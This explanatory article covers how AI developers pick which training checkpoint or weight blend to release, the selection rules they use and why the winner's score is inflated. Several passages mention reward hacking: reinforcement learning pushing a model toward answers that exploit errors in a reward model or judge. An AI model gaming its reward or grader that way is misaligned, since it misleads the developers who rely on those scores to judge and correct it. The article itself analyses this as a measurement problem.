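# Why AI developers release one model checkpoint and not another, and how little they say about it

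## What is a checkpoint, and which choices lie between training and release?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's parameters at one point in training. The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, saves dozens or hundreds of checkpoints and releases one of them, or a blend of several. That choice determines how the product answers its users and which model's test scores the developer should publish. Measurements, judgment, deadlines and money all influence it.

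### Parameters, steps and runs

A language model's parameters are numbers. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion of them. The parameters and the model's architecture (the fixed layout of its calculations) together determine how probable the model makes each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The parameters start with random values. In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. One step of A.X K2's training covered about 64 million tokens.

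A training run is one execution of this procedure with fixed data, fixed settings and a fixed random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Runs are long; for example, the first stage for the smaller version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ended at step 1,413,814, according to the list of checkpoints in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Researchers write θ<sub>t</sub> for the parameters at step t. A run produces a series θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a checkpoint is any member of the series saved to disk. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 for one of its models.

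Developers save so many checkpoints partly so that they can resume training after a crash. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took more than six weeks on up to 1,024 processors, including restarts after crashes. A restart requires the parameters, the state of the optimizer (the component that works out the adjustments to them, partly from its record of earlier adjustments), the position in the training schedule and the place in the data. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 training states that restore all of these exactly. They do not restore the random-number generator, so a resumed run draws different noise and will not retrace the original run.

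The other reason to save checkpoints is to compare them. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* tells customers who adapt its Gemini models that they can compare checkpoints and pick the best one "before overfitting", which is when a model keeps fitting its training examples more closely but gets worse on new ones. To tell when overfitting begins, a developer needs a validation set, a group of examples held out of training and used to choose between checkpoints. A test set is also held out, but the developer uses it only to measure the checkpoint already chosen.

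In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) taught the model to handle long documents, using the RULER benchmark as their validation set to guide development. They saved a second benchmark, HELMET, as their test set for the final checkpoints. The separation was imperfect because the two benchmarks overlap, mostly in tasks so easy that models get nearly everything right.

### From pretraining to a product

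Olmo 3's development is easy to follow because Ai2 publishes nearly everything about it. The larger version has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data, much of it mathematics and programming, and a further stage trained the model to handle longer text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant.

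Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Ai2 began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers. It then used preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program or another model grades them. Everything up to the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

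Other developers arrange the stages differently. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and gave the smaller of their two models a last stage that trains it toward a published charter of values. They also published a checkpoint from the end of every stage, so four earlier versions of the finished 8-billion-parameter model are public. Each stage starts from the checkpoint the developer picked at the end of the previous stage, so an early choice affects the final product.

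Along this path a developer makes three kinds of choice, and discussions of "the checkpoint" often run them together.

One choice is which checkpoint to take from a training run. The last checkpoint is sometimes the wrong choice, even though it is the obvious one. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared fine-tuned checkpoints as starting points for reinforcement learning. The checkpoint after 16 passes through the data solved more problems on the first attempt than the one after eight, but it was the worse starting point because reinforcement learning from it eventually collapsed. Reinforcement learning also collapsed when it started from the checkpoint after a single pass, which had not yet learned to use its tools well.

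Developers also choose which run, or which recipe, to use. To fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ai2 ran four copies of the stage in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. Staff then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Searching within one run cannot replace comparing runs. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a much longer run. The checkpoints did worse throughout, on general tasks and on mathematics, probably because a complete run takes smaller steps toward the end, which lets the model settle, and the longer run had not yet reached that phase. A developer who judged a recipe by a mid-run checkpoint would underrate it.

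The remaining choice is which candidate to release. A candidate is any checkpoint or blend being considered for release, such as the fine-tuned Olmo 3 checkpoints that Ai2 staff compared after the four runs. A release candidate is the one the developer puts forward for the final tests before launch. An appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes something close to a release candidate, a checkpoint that the developers "would have released" without merging. They compared later checkpoints and blends with it, and an average of 13 late checkpoints got the best overall rank.

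Timing can determine which checkpoint a developer releases as much as quality does. Ai2 released its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the same run for another 21 days and released the checkpoint from step 2,300 as Olmo 3.1 Think. The score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on a test of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Ettinger and colleagues say they stopped at step 2,300 because of limits on computing power, and that performance had not yet levelled off.

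Before launch, the large companies also test whether a model is dangerous. They report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI promised that the system card would include details of its safety, security and alignment testing. Some of those tests use a helpful-only version, which has not had the training that teaches refusal, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it declines every dangerous request. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether it could run an influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short, and the fully trained model kept refusing. A helpful-only version has its own set of parameters, so a score for dangerous ability may describe that version and not the model that customers get.

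### Releases that were never a point in any run

A developer need not pick a single checkpoint. Weight averaging combines the parameters of several ("weights" is another word for parameters), number by number, into one model. *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives the usual formula for n checkpoints from one run, saved τ steps apart:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} w_i\,\theta_{t-i\tau}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} w_i = 1$$

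Each w is the share that a checkpoint gets in the average. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with values (1, 3) in one checkpoint and (3, 1) in another. With equal shares, the average is (2, 2), a point the training run may never have passed through. In a model with billions of parameters, the run almost certainly never passed through the average.

*QAM* (2026) traces averaging checkpoints from a single training run to Izmailov and colleagues in 2018, and averaging models from separate runs, known as "model soups", to Wortsman and colleagues in 2022. SK Telecom averaged the last six checkpoints of A.X K2's pretraining, which were only 25 steps apart, counting later ones more heavily. It reports that the average consistently beat each of the six. The usual explanation is that each checkpoint carries some random error from the last few batches, and averaging cancels part of it.

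For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ai2 ran midtraining twice with different seeds and averaged the two resulting models. On a group of mathematics benchmarks, the two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4, and the averaged model scored 69.7. Ai2 started the next stage from the averaged model, then averaged three checkpoints from that stage, at steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921, to make the released base model. Early trials on the 7-billion-parameter version showed no similar gain, so Ai2 kept the midtraining checkpoint from a single run for that version.

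Developers can also merge specialist models instead of choosing between them. For the company model in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), the developers started three separate reinforcement-learning runs from one fine-tuned checkpoint, each for a different kind of task, and merged the results. They found the proportions by grid search, trying many combinations and scoring each. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merge for a model that controls robots, with proportions intended to balance performance across general and robotic tasks.

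Blending checkpoints complicates the question of why a developer released one checkpoint and not another. Every set of proportions is a new candidate and requires no further training, so there can be a very large number of candidates. A blend also has no step number, and the training log only has scores for the checkpoints that went into it, so the developer has to test the blend itself.

### Product names, identifiers and checkpoints

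The public rarely sees a checkpoint's own name. At Anthropic, for example, there are layers between that name and the one the public uses. A program that calls an Anthropic model must supply an identifier, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains what each form of identifier stands for.

| Kind of name | Example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | a model as the company sells it |
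| Alias | claude-sonnet-4-5 | the most recent dated version of that product |
| Dated identifier | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | one fixed set of parameters |
| Checkpoint name | stage1-step656000 (Olmo 3, 32B) | the parameters at one step of one training stage |

An alias can come to refer to a different model when a new dated version appears. A dated identifier cannot. With the 4.6 generation Anthropic dropped the dates, so that claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to a single fixed version. The company calls the opposite belief a common misconception, which is not surprising when two names that differ by one digit follow different rules. Even a fixed identifier covers only the parameters and configuration. Anthropic may change the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, and behaviour can shift slightly as a result. (Whether an outsider can confirm that the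 model in service is the one the developer tested is a separate problem.)

OpenAI names its models differently. It calls versions that a customer can lock in "snapshots." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot or alias, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. None of these identifiers, from either company, shows which training step or run a model came from, or whether it is a blend.

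Open developers publish step numbers, but it can still be hard to tell which checkpoint became the released model. Olmo 3's step counter restarts with each stage, so the list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) includes step 1,000 three times. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the files that Ai2 offers as the main version of its older OLMo 2 models with the numbered checkpoints. The main file of the smallest chat model was the checkpoint from step 2,000. The main file of the 13-billion-parameter base model matched two checkpoints, one labeled pretraining and the other midtraining, so at least one label is presumably wrong. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could place the final release of an experimental Olmo 3 model only somewhere after step 1,900, because Ai2 had not documented the step.

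### Five parts of a reason

A selection rationale is a full answer to the question "Why this version?" It has five parts, and a developer can give some of them without the others.

1. The alternatives: which other checkpoints, runs or blends were open to the developer. For the midtraining of the larger Olmo 3 these were two runs and their average, and Ai2 published scores for all three.

2. The rule: the procedure that turns measurements into a choice. "Take the last checkpoint" is a rule, and so is "take the highest average on these ten benchmarks". Ettinger and colleagues write that they picked fine-tuning candidates "based on our evaluation suite", which identifies the measurements but leaves open how much mathematics is worth how much chat.

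3. The evidence: the results for each alternative, with their uncertainty. *PAN 2* (2026) compares the released model, a blend of 70% of one checkpoint and 30% of another, with two other blends. Human reviewers put the released one first, but the margins of 18 and 28 rating points came with error ranges that include zero. The evidence is public, and it does not settle which blend is best.

4. Departures from the rule: cases where the rule favoured one candidate and the developer took another. Had the rule in the tool-use experiment been to take the checkpoint with the most problems solved, starting from the eight-pass checkpoint would have been a departure, and the later collapse would have justified it. Ai2 left room for departures when its staff put informal "vibe-test" questions to each fine-tuned candidate after the benchmarks.

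5. Who decided. A research lead, a product manager and a safety committee can look at the same scores and want different models. It is also possible that nobody decided: in Google Cloud's tuning service the last checkpoint becomes the default, and it goes into use unless the customer picks another.

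## How do developers pick one checkpoint over the others?

Most selection rules work the same way. The developer computes a score for every checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint with the best one. For checkpoints c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>T</sub> from one training run, and a validation set S, the choice is

$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \,\in\, \{c_1,\dots,c_T\}}{\arg\max}\; s(c; S)$$

Here s is the score, and "arg max" means the checkpoint with the highest score. A developer who measures errors picks the lowest instead. Nearly all the disagreement is about what s should be. A score that closely tracks how useful the model is can take a lot of resources to measure, and one that takes fewer may have little to do with usefulness.

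### The last checkpoint

One rule is to keep c<sub>T</sub>, the checkpoint at the end of the run. This requires no score, validation set or extra computing. Google Cloud's tuning service does this by default, but it also saves around ten checkpoints from a long job and can run an automatic evaluation after each one.

The rule does better than one might expect. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested three scoring rules against it on 60 fine-tuning runs in mathematics, and none clearly beat it. One likely reason, as with EvoLM, is that the training steps get smaller near the end of a run, which lets the model settle.

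Choosing the last checkpoint fails when a run goes wrong late, as reinforcement learning runs are prone to do. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes checkpoints from nearby steps of the same run that differ drastically in quality. Developers who follow this rule also still have to decide when to stop the run, which determines which checkpoint they choose. For Olmo 3.1 Think, limits on computing power determined which checkpoint came last.

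### Lowest validation loss

Loss is the number that fine-tuning on examples tries to reduce. It measures how improbable the model finds the reference answers, which are the answers that come with the examples. For prompts x<sub>i</sub> whose reference answers have tokens y<sub>i1</sub>, y<sub>i2</sub> and so on, with N answer tokens in total, the loss of checkpoint c is

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p_c\left(y_{ij} \mid x_i,\; y_{i1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right)$$

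The developer computes the loss on the validation set and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest value. Some papers use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and gives the same ranking. This method takes little compute because the model only has to read each example once, and it generates no text that would need grading.

In post-training, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often picks one from too early in the run. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe an example from InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following instructions. They fine-tuned the model for 16 epochs (passes through the training data). Validation loss indicated overfitting after one epoch, but more epochs kept improving people's ratings of the model's answers.

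*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The developers trained the model, which has 3 billion parameters, on examples from a much larger one. They measured the loss on 818 held-out tasks and the success rate on 3,000 other questions. The loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the best success rate always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the success rate by between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

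The harm from picking a checkpoint by its loss varies a lot. On 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them in mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that the lowest-loss checkpoint was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) found a larger gap when it tested a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The checkpoint the developers picked by comparing answers scored 29.77%, while the one they would have picked by loss scored 16.5%.

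Loss is an imperfect guide to how well a model works, partly because of how it is calculated. It measures the probability a model assigns to one particular answer, word for word. Many requests have hundreds of good answers, and a model that settles on its own phrasing assigns less probability to the reference answer without getting any worse. The calculation also supplies the correct earlier tokens at every point, whereas in use the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. This difference matters most for agents, because their early errors affect every later step.

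The logarithm is a further problem because it penalizes confident errors heavily. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times, which tends to make the model more confident even in its wrong answers. Suppose the validation set is ten yes-or-no questions. An early checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on the other three, so it gets 70% right with a loss of 0.63. A later checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. It gets 80% right, but its two errors raise its loss to 0.93, so a developer who picks by loss would keep the early checkpoint even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

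How much each of these effects contributes is unclear. Chang and colleagues chose not to look for the mechanism. All three should be milder in pretraining, where the model sees most texts only once or a few times and its only task is to predict text.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, concludes that selecting by validation loss is sound among fine-tuning runs that share a model, a dataset and a tuning method. In 14 of the 16 combinations it tested, runs with lower loss also got higher marks for the quality of their answers. In the other two, the losses were too close together to be much use for ranking the runs.

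Both results can be true. That comparison was between runs with different settings, whereas the comparisons in which loss was a poor guide were between epochs of the same run, often long after the loss had started to rise. Loss may therefore be a reasonable way to choose a learning rate even if it is a poor way to decide when to stop training.

### Grading the answers the model writes

The obvious remedy is to let each checkpoint answer the validation questions and count the correct answers. With n questions, and a<sub>c</sub>(x) for the answer that checkpoint c gives to question x, the score is

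$$A(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_c(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The symbol **1**[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A program generates the answers, extracts the final result from each, converts it to a standard form (so "1/2" matches "0.5", for example) and compares it with the answer key.

Generating answers takes far more computing than reading them. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested every recipe with runs of three, five and seven epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, which made 15 checkpoints per recipe. Each checkpoint had to answer 3,000 questions, with up to four searches per question, so choosing one checkpoint for a recipe took 45,000 attempts at answering a question.

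In one of the seven-epoch runs, the success rates after each epoch were 45.4, 49.3, 51.7, 51.1, 51.7, 52.1 and 51.8%. The sixth epoch had the highest score, but each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so any of the last five checkpoints could be the best. The developers say it remains an open question how to choose reliably with a small testing budget.

The rule also requires a task with an answer key. Advice, summaries and conversation have none, so developers often use another language model as a judge. For *Instruct-SkillMix*, the developers set aside 100 examples and had the checkpoint from each epoch answer them. They kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate, from epoch 11 of 15, after correcting for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. Judging all 15 checkpoints took just under twice as many calls to the judge as one full AlpacaEval test of the winner,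 so this rule is practical. However, the choice also reflects the judge's other, less well-known preferences.

Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs neither an answer key nor a judge. Every checkpoint answers every question, and the most common answer to each question becomes the provisional key:

$$a^*(x) = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t(x)=a\right]$$

Here a<sub>t</sub>(x) is the answer from checkpoint t. The developer keeps the checkpoint that agrees with this key most often. Nobody has to write correct answers for this rule, but every checkpoint still has to generate its own. The rule did about as well as counting correct answers. They beat the loss rule by 0.85 and 0.71 points, and neither clearly beat the last checkpoint.

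If checkpoints are scored by how well they agree with each other, an error that most of them share counts as the correct answer. A checkpoint that has just learned to solve a kind of problem that all the others get wrong will lose marks for its correct answers, so the method favours typical checkpoints over exceptional ones. It also works only when answers are short enough to match exactly, so it can't be used for essays.

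### Reward models, and choosing by hand

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model whose answers people liked, rather than one chosen for correctness. Asking people to rate every checkpoint would have been slow, so they chose by the scores of a reward model, a second model they had trained to predict human ratings.

To train it, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and its training adjusts these numbers to fit the rankings. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer y<sub>w</sub> to answer y<sub>l</sub> as

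$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Two responses with the same reward-model score are equally likely to be preferred, while a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. To choose among its fine-tuned models, the team ran them on the validation prompts and kept the one with the highest score. It applied the same rule to two other versions of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public datasets for comparison. The team also used the score to judge a contest in which two of the authors each had an hour to write the best instructions to put in front of GPT-3's prompts.

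Collecting rankings is expensive, but a reward model trained on them can then score each new checkpoint with little compute. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it scored had 175 billion. But a reward model only approximates its raters' preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from four-fifths of their contractors, the models predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models were nearly as good at predicting a contractor's preferences as another contractor would be, though this still leaves many close calls between checkpoints to chance.

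A more serious problem arises when a developeruses the same reward model to train the model and to choose a checkpoint. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The checkpoint with the highest score may then be the one that has exploited the most errors. Ouyang and colleagues describe their selection rule for supervised fine-tuning, which avoids this problem because it does not train against a reward model.

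A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) picked a checkpoint by hand, without using a score. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity did not track the quality of the answers, so they used 50 held-out prompts to choose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs. The people who wrote those prompts had also written 200 of the training examples, so the prompts probably favoured the kinds of request the model had trained on.

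Someone who chooses a checkpoint by reading its outputs notices when the model has become preachy or repetitive, or has started to invent facts, even if nobody thought to measure those problems. But nobody else can repeat the choice, because two people with the same 50 prompts may want different checkpoints and no formula settles the disagreement.

Developers can make human preference more systematic by showing people pairs of answers, one from each candidate, without saying which is which. The usual score is the win rate, counting a tie as half a win:

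$$w = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

This is expensive. Comparing ten checkpoints with a common baseline on 300 prompts takes 3,000 judgments, even if only one person judges each comparison. Zhou and colleagues measured how often pairs of people agreed when judging their final model's answers, giving half credit when only one person called a tie. Agreement ranged from 78% to 82%. An A/B test moves the comparison to real users, who supply many judgments for free. But users can only judge what they see, so they may prefer an answer that is wrong.

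### A rule fixed in advance

Choosing by hand leaves room for suspicion that the developer looked at the final test results first. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, wrote their rule down in enough detail to remove most of that suspicion. They trained models to understand implied meaning, such as what someone is getting at by calling a town a chimney. (It is dirty.) Their stated aim was to avoid the bias of taking the last checkpoint or a hand-picked one. The procedure for each model goes like this:

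1. Save a checkpoint after every step of reinforcement learning.
2. Have the original model write a fresh batch of questions, separate from the batch used for training. Draw 100 questions in each of six categories, and discard any that also appear in the training data.
3. Have every checkpoint answer every question once, with the randomness in its answers switched off.
4. Ask the original model, as judge, whether each answer matches the reference answer. Count it as correct if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds its probability of "no" by more than 0.8.
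5. Keep the checkpoint with the most correct answers. In an exact tie, keep the later one.

The batch size and the number of training questions imply that each run had fewer than 100 steps, and so fewer than 60,000 short answers, which is practical for models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. The selection questions share no items with the four benchmarks the team used for its published results, so those results did not influence the choice.

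The weak point is the judge, which also assigned the rewards during training, with the same 0.8 cutoff. Park and colleagues openly describe their selection score as the training reward measured on new questions. When two of them checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, they agreed with 80, and they considered 78% of the answers it had accepted to be correct. If reinforcement learning taught the model to write the kind of wrong answer that this judge accepts, selection by the same judge would favor the checkpoint that had learned to do so best. Using new questions does not fix this problem, but using a different judge might.

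The tie-break is also less neutral than it looks. Park and colleagues call the later checkpoint the more conservative choice because it has had more training. Another developer could reasonably call the earlier one conservative because it has changed less from a model people already know.

### Scores from the training log

All the rules that need generated answers require extra computing, but reinforcement learning already produces and grades answers. Nguyen and colleagues proposed choosing checkpoints from those records alone. They argue that a checkpoint's results on the hardest recent questions are more informative than its average reward, which is a poor guide because easy questions dominate it.

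In their experiments the model answered eight questions at each step, eight times each. The log keeps the reward for every answer and the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens. For an answer a with T tokens to a question q, the uncertainty is

$$U(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(a_t \mid q,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

This looks like the formula for loss, but it uses the model's own answer in place of a reference answer. A high value means that the model was unsure of what it was writing. To score a checkpoint C, the developer takes all the questions from the last δ steps before it, averages the uncertainty over the answers to each question, and keeps the p% of questions with the highest uncertainty. Call that group W<sub>p</sub>(C). The score is the average reward on the group:

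$$\text{Score}(C) = \frac{1}{|W_p(C)|}\sum_{q\,\in\,W_p(C)} R_q$$

R<sub>q</sub> is the average reward over the eight answers to question q. Nothing here requires running the model again.

The team tried the rule with three models, three training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, for 36 comparisons in all. The rule's checkpoint was the best or tied for best in 20 of them, compared with seven for the last checkpoint. Using a validation set, the textbook method, requires far more resources but did surprisingly badly, and it never gave the best result with one of the three training sets.

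These results are less secure than they look. None of the models had more than about a billion parameters. The team also set p separately for each model and training set, picking the value that did best on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that is also one of the four benchmarks in the results. This gives the new rule an advantage in a quarter of the comparisons.

The scores also rest on very few questions. With a window of 100 steps and p at 3%, which the team used for its smallest model, the score comes from about 24 questions. The team reports that a window of 10 steps works about as well, but at 3% that would leave only two or three questions. Checkpoints are also scored on different questions, since each window covers a different stretch of training. The answers come from versions of the model just before the checkpoint, not from the checkpoint itself. Still, the rule takes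 very little compute, so a developer could use it to shorten a list of candidates before running a proper test.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Developers who average the weights of several checkpoints still have to decide which checkpoints to include. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which compares ways of merging checkpoints from midtraining, describes two of the ways to do this. One is the model soup, an equal average of the final checkpoints from several separate runs. The other ranks the checkpoints within a single run by a validation score and averages the best K. This second method has the same problems as picking a single checkpoint by its score, and the developer also has to choose K. *Trajectory Soup* advises anyone who repeats the work to record every value of K they tried, the tie-breaking rule and the data used for selection.

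A third recipe, the "greedy soup" of Wortsman and colleagues, starts with the best single model and goes down the ranking, adding each model to the average only if doing so improves the validation score. This takes one test per model.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) covers 70 versions of an image-recognition model fine-tuned on ImageNet. It gives each version's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on images that differ systematically from those in ImageNet.

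| Choice | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| Best single model on unfamiliar images | 78.1% | 50.7% |
| Equal average of all 70 | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.7% |

Unlike either single model, both averages do well on both measures. But neither average beats the other on both, so a developer still has to decide how much performance on unfamiliar images matters.

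Averaging checkpoints has had mixed results for language models. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a clear success. The developers started three short runs from one base checkpoint, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the three resulting checkpoints equally. On MATH-500, the average beat each of the three runs and the base checkpoint. The developers released the averaged model, which solved 68.4% of the problems directly and 80.2% when it could reason first.

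With other averages, a small change in proportions can change the score sharply. A log in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) covers attempts to improve a system that carries out command-line tasks. A blend of 25% of one model and 75% of another solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, while a blend of 30% and 70% solved 5. An equal average of three checkpoints solved 10. The system kept the first blend, as its rule required. With only 50 tasks, some of the gap between 12 and 5 may be luck, and trying more proportions makes a lucky high score more likely.

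### Several measures at once

Each rule so far produces a single number. A developer of a general assistant has dozens of scores, for mathematics, coding, chat, safety and so on, and no checkpoint is likely to be the best on all of them.

The usual solution is an average, in which each measure s<sub>k</sub> gets a weight w<sub>k</sub>:

$$s(c) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(c)$$

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier post-training recipe from Ai2, weights all its evaluations equally when it calculates overall performance, so a skill's weight depends on how many scores it has. Two of the twelve scores in the report's main tables come from versions of the same coding test, while six separate safety tests are combined into one score.

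The report gives results after each stage of post-training, and for the 8-billion-parameter model they are as follows.

| After | Average of 12 | Safety | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.6 | 93.1 | 12.4 |
| Preference tuning | 64.7 | 87.2 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 85.5 | 34.5 |

The average rose and safety fell at every stage. The 7.6-point fall in safety lowered the average by only 0.6 points, while the improvement in chat raised it by 1.8. Ai2 meant these stages to follow one another and was not choosing between them, but a developer who was choosing would take the last model if they went by the average and the first if they went by safety. Ettinger and colleagues put informal questions to their Olmo 3 candidates, so the weights depended partly on staff judgment.

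Another solution is to set pass-or-fail thresholds. The developer picks a minimum τ<sub>k</sub> for each measure, discards every checkpoint that misses one, and takes the best of the rest on the measure that matters most:

$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \,\in\, F}{\arg\max}\; s_1(c), \qquad F = \{\,c : s_k(c) \ge \tau_k \text{ for every } k\,\}$$

With a minimum safety threshold, unlike an average, a gain in chat cannot make up for a safety score below the threshold. A tie-break settles equal scores. If every checkpoint fails, the developer has to train again or lower the threshold. A checkpoint that refuses 949 of 1,000 dangerous requests fails a 95% threshold and one that refuses 951 passes, although a difference of two requests in a thousand is almost no evidence of which is safer. The rule also gives no credit for improvement above the threshold.

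A stricter approach is to keep the current choice unless another candidate beats it on every benchmark. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the developers had already chosen a single late checkpoint, from step 1,056,000, and tested 22 blends against it. One blend was an equal average of three late checkpoints picked by their test results. The developers kept the single checkpoint because no blend was uniformly better. This approach protects against switching to a candidate that scored well by chance, but it also strongly favours whichever candidate came first, since with enough benchmarks almost nothing is better on all of them.

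An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A developer has four checkpoints from one run and measures the share of mathematics problems each one solves, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and the average time it takes to answer. (All four produce tokens equally fast, but later checkpoints write longer answers.)

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Refusals | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
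| A (step 1,000) | 70% | 99% | 5 |
| B (step 2,000) | 78% | 96% | 9 |
| C (step 3,000) | 84% | 88% | 12 |
| D (step 4,000) | 82% | 91% | 14 |

Suppose the developer wants the most capable model and takes the highest mathematics score. The winner is C.

Suppose instead that all three measures matter equally. To average them, the developer has to turn seconds into points, and decides to give an instant answer 100 points and subtract 5 for each second. The speed scores are then 75, 55, 40 and 30, and the averages are 81.3 for A, 76.3 for B, 70.7 for C and 67.7 for D, so A wins.

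Or suppose that the model must refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests and answer within 10 seconds, and that mathematics decides among those that pass. C and D fail both tests. B beats A on mathematics, so the winner is B. (A developer who just keeps the last checkpoint releases D.)

Each of these rules is defensible, and small changes to a rule can also change which checkpoint it selects. If each second subtracts one point instead of five, B's average overtakes A's, 88.3 to 88.0. If the refusal threshold is 97% instead of 95%, only A passes. A developer who had already decided on a checkpoint could find a defensible rule that selects it, and someone who sees only the table and the released model cannot tell whether the developer chose the rule or the checkpoint first.

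## How far can the winning checkpoint's score be trusted?

The winning checkpoint's score is usually too high, even if the developer does nothing dishonest. Every test score is partly luck, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest score tends to keep one that had good luck, and that luck does not carry over to new questions. Selection bias is the amount by which this luck inflates the winner's score.

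### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer tests K checkpoints, and write the score of checkpoint k as

$$s_k = q_k + e_k$$

Here q<sub>k</sub> is the checkpoint's true accuracy, the share of questions it would get right on an endless test of the same kind, and e<sub>k</sub> is luck. For a checkpoint that the developer picked in advance, the luck averages zero. Now suppose that all K checkpoints are equally good, with true accuracy q. The average score of the winner is

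$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k s_k\right] = q + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k e_k\right]$$

and the last term is the selection bias. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of a popular public ranking of chatbots, prove that it is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is no higher than x. The best of K independent scores is no higher than x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)<sup>K</sup>. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one. The gap between their averages is

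$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^K\right)dx$$

which is zero only if the scores do not vary at all.

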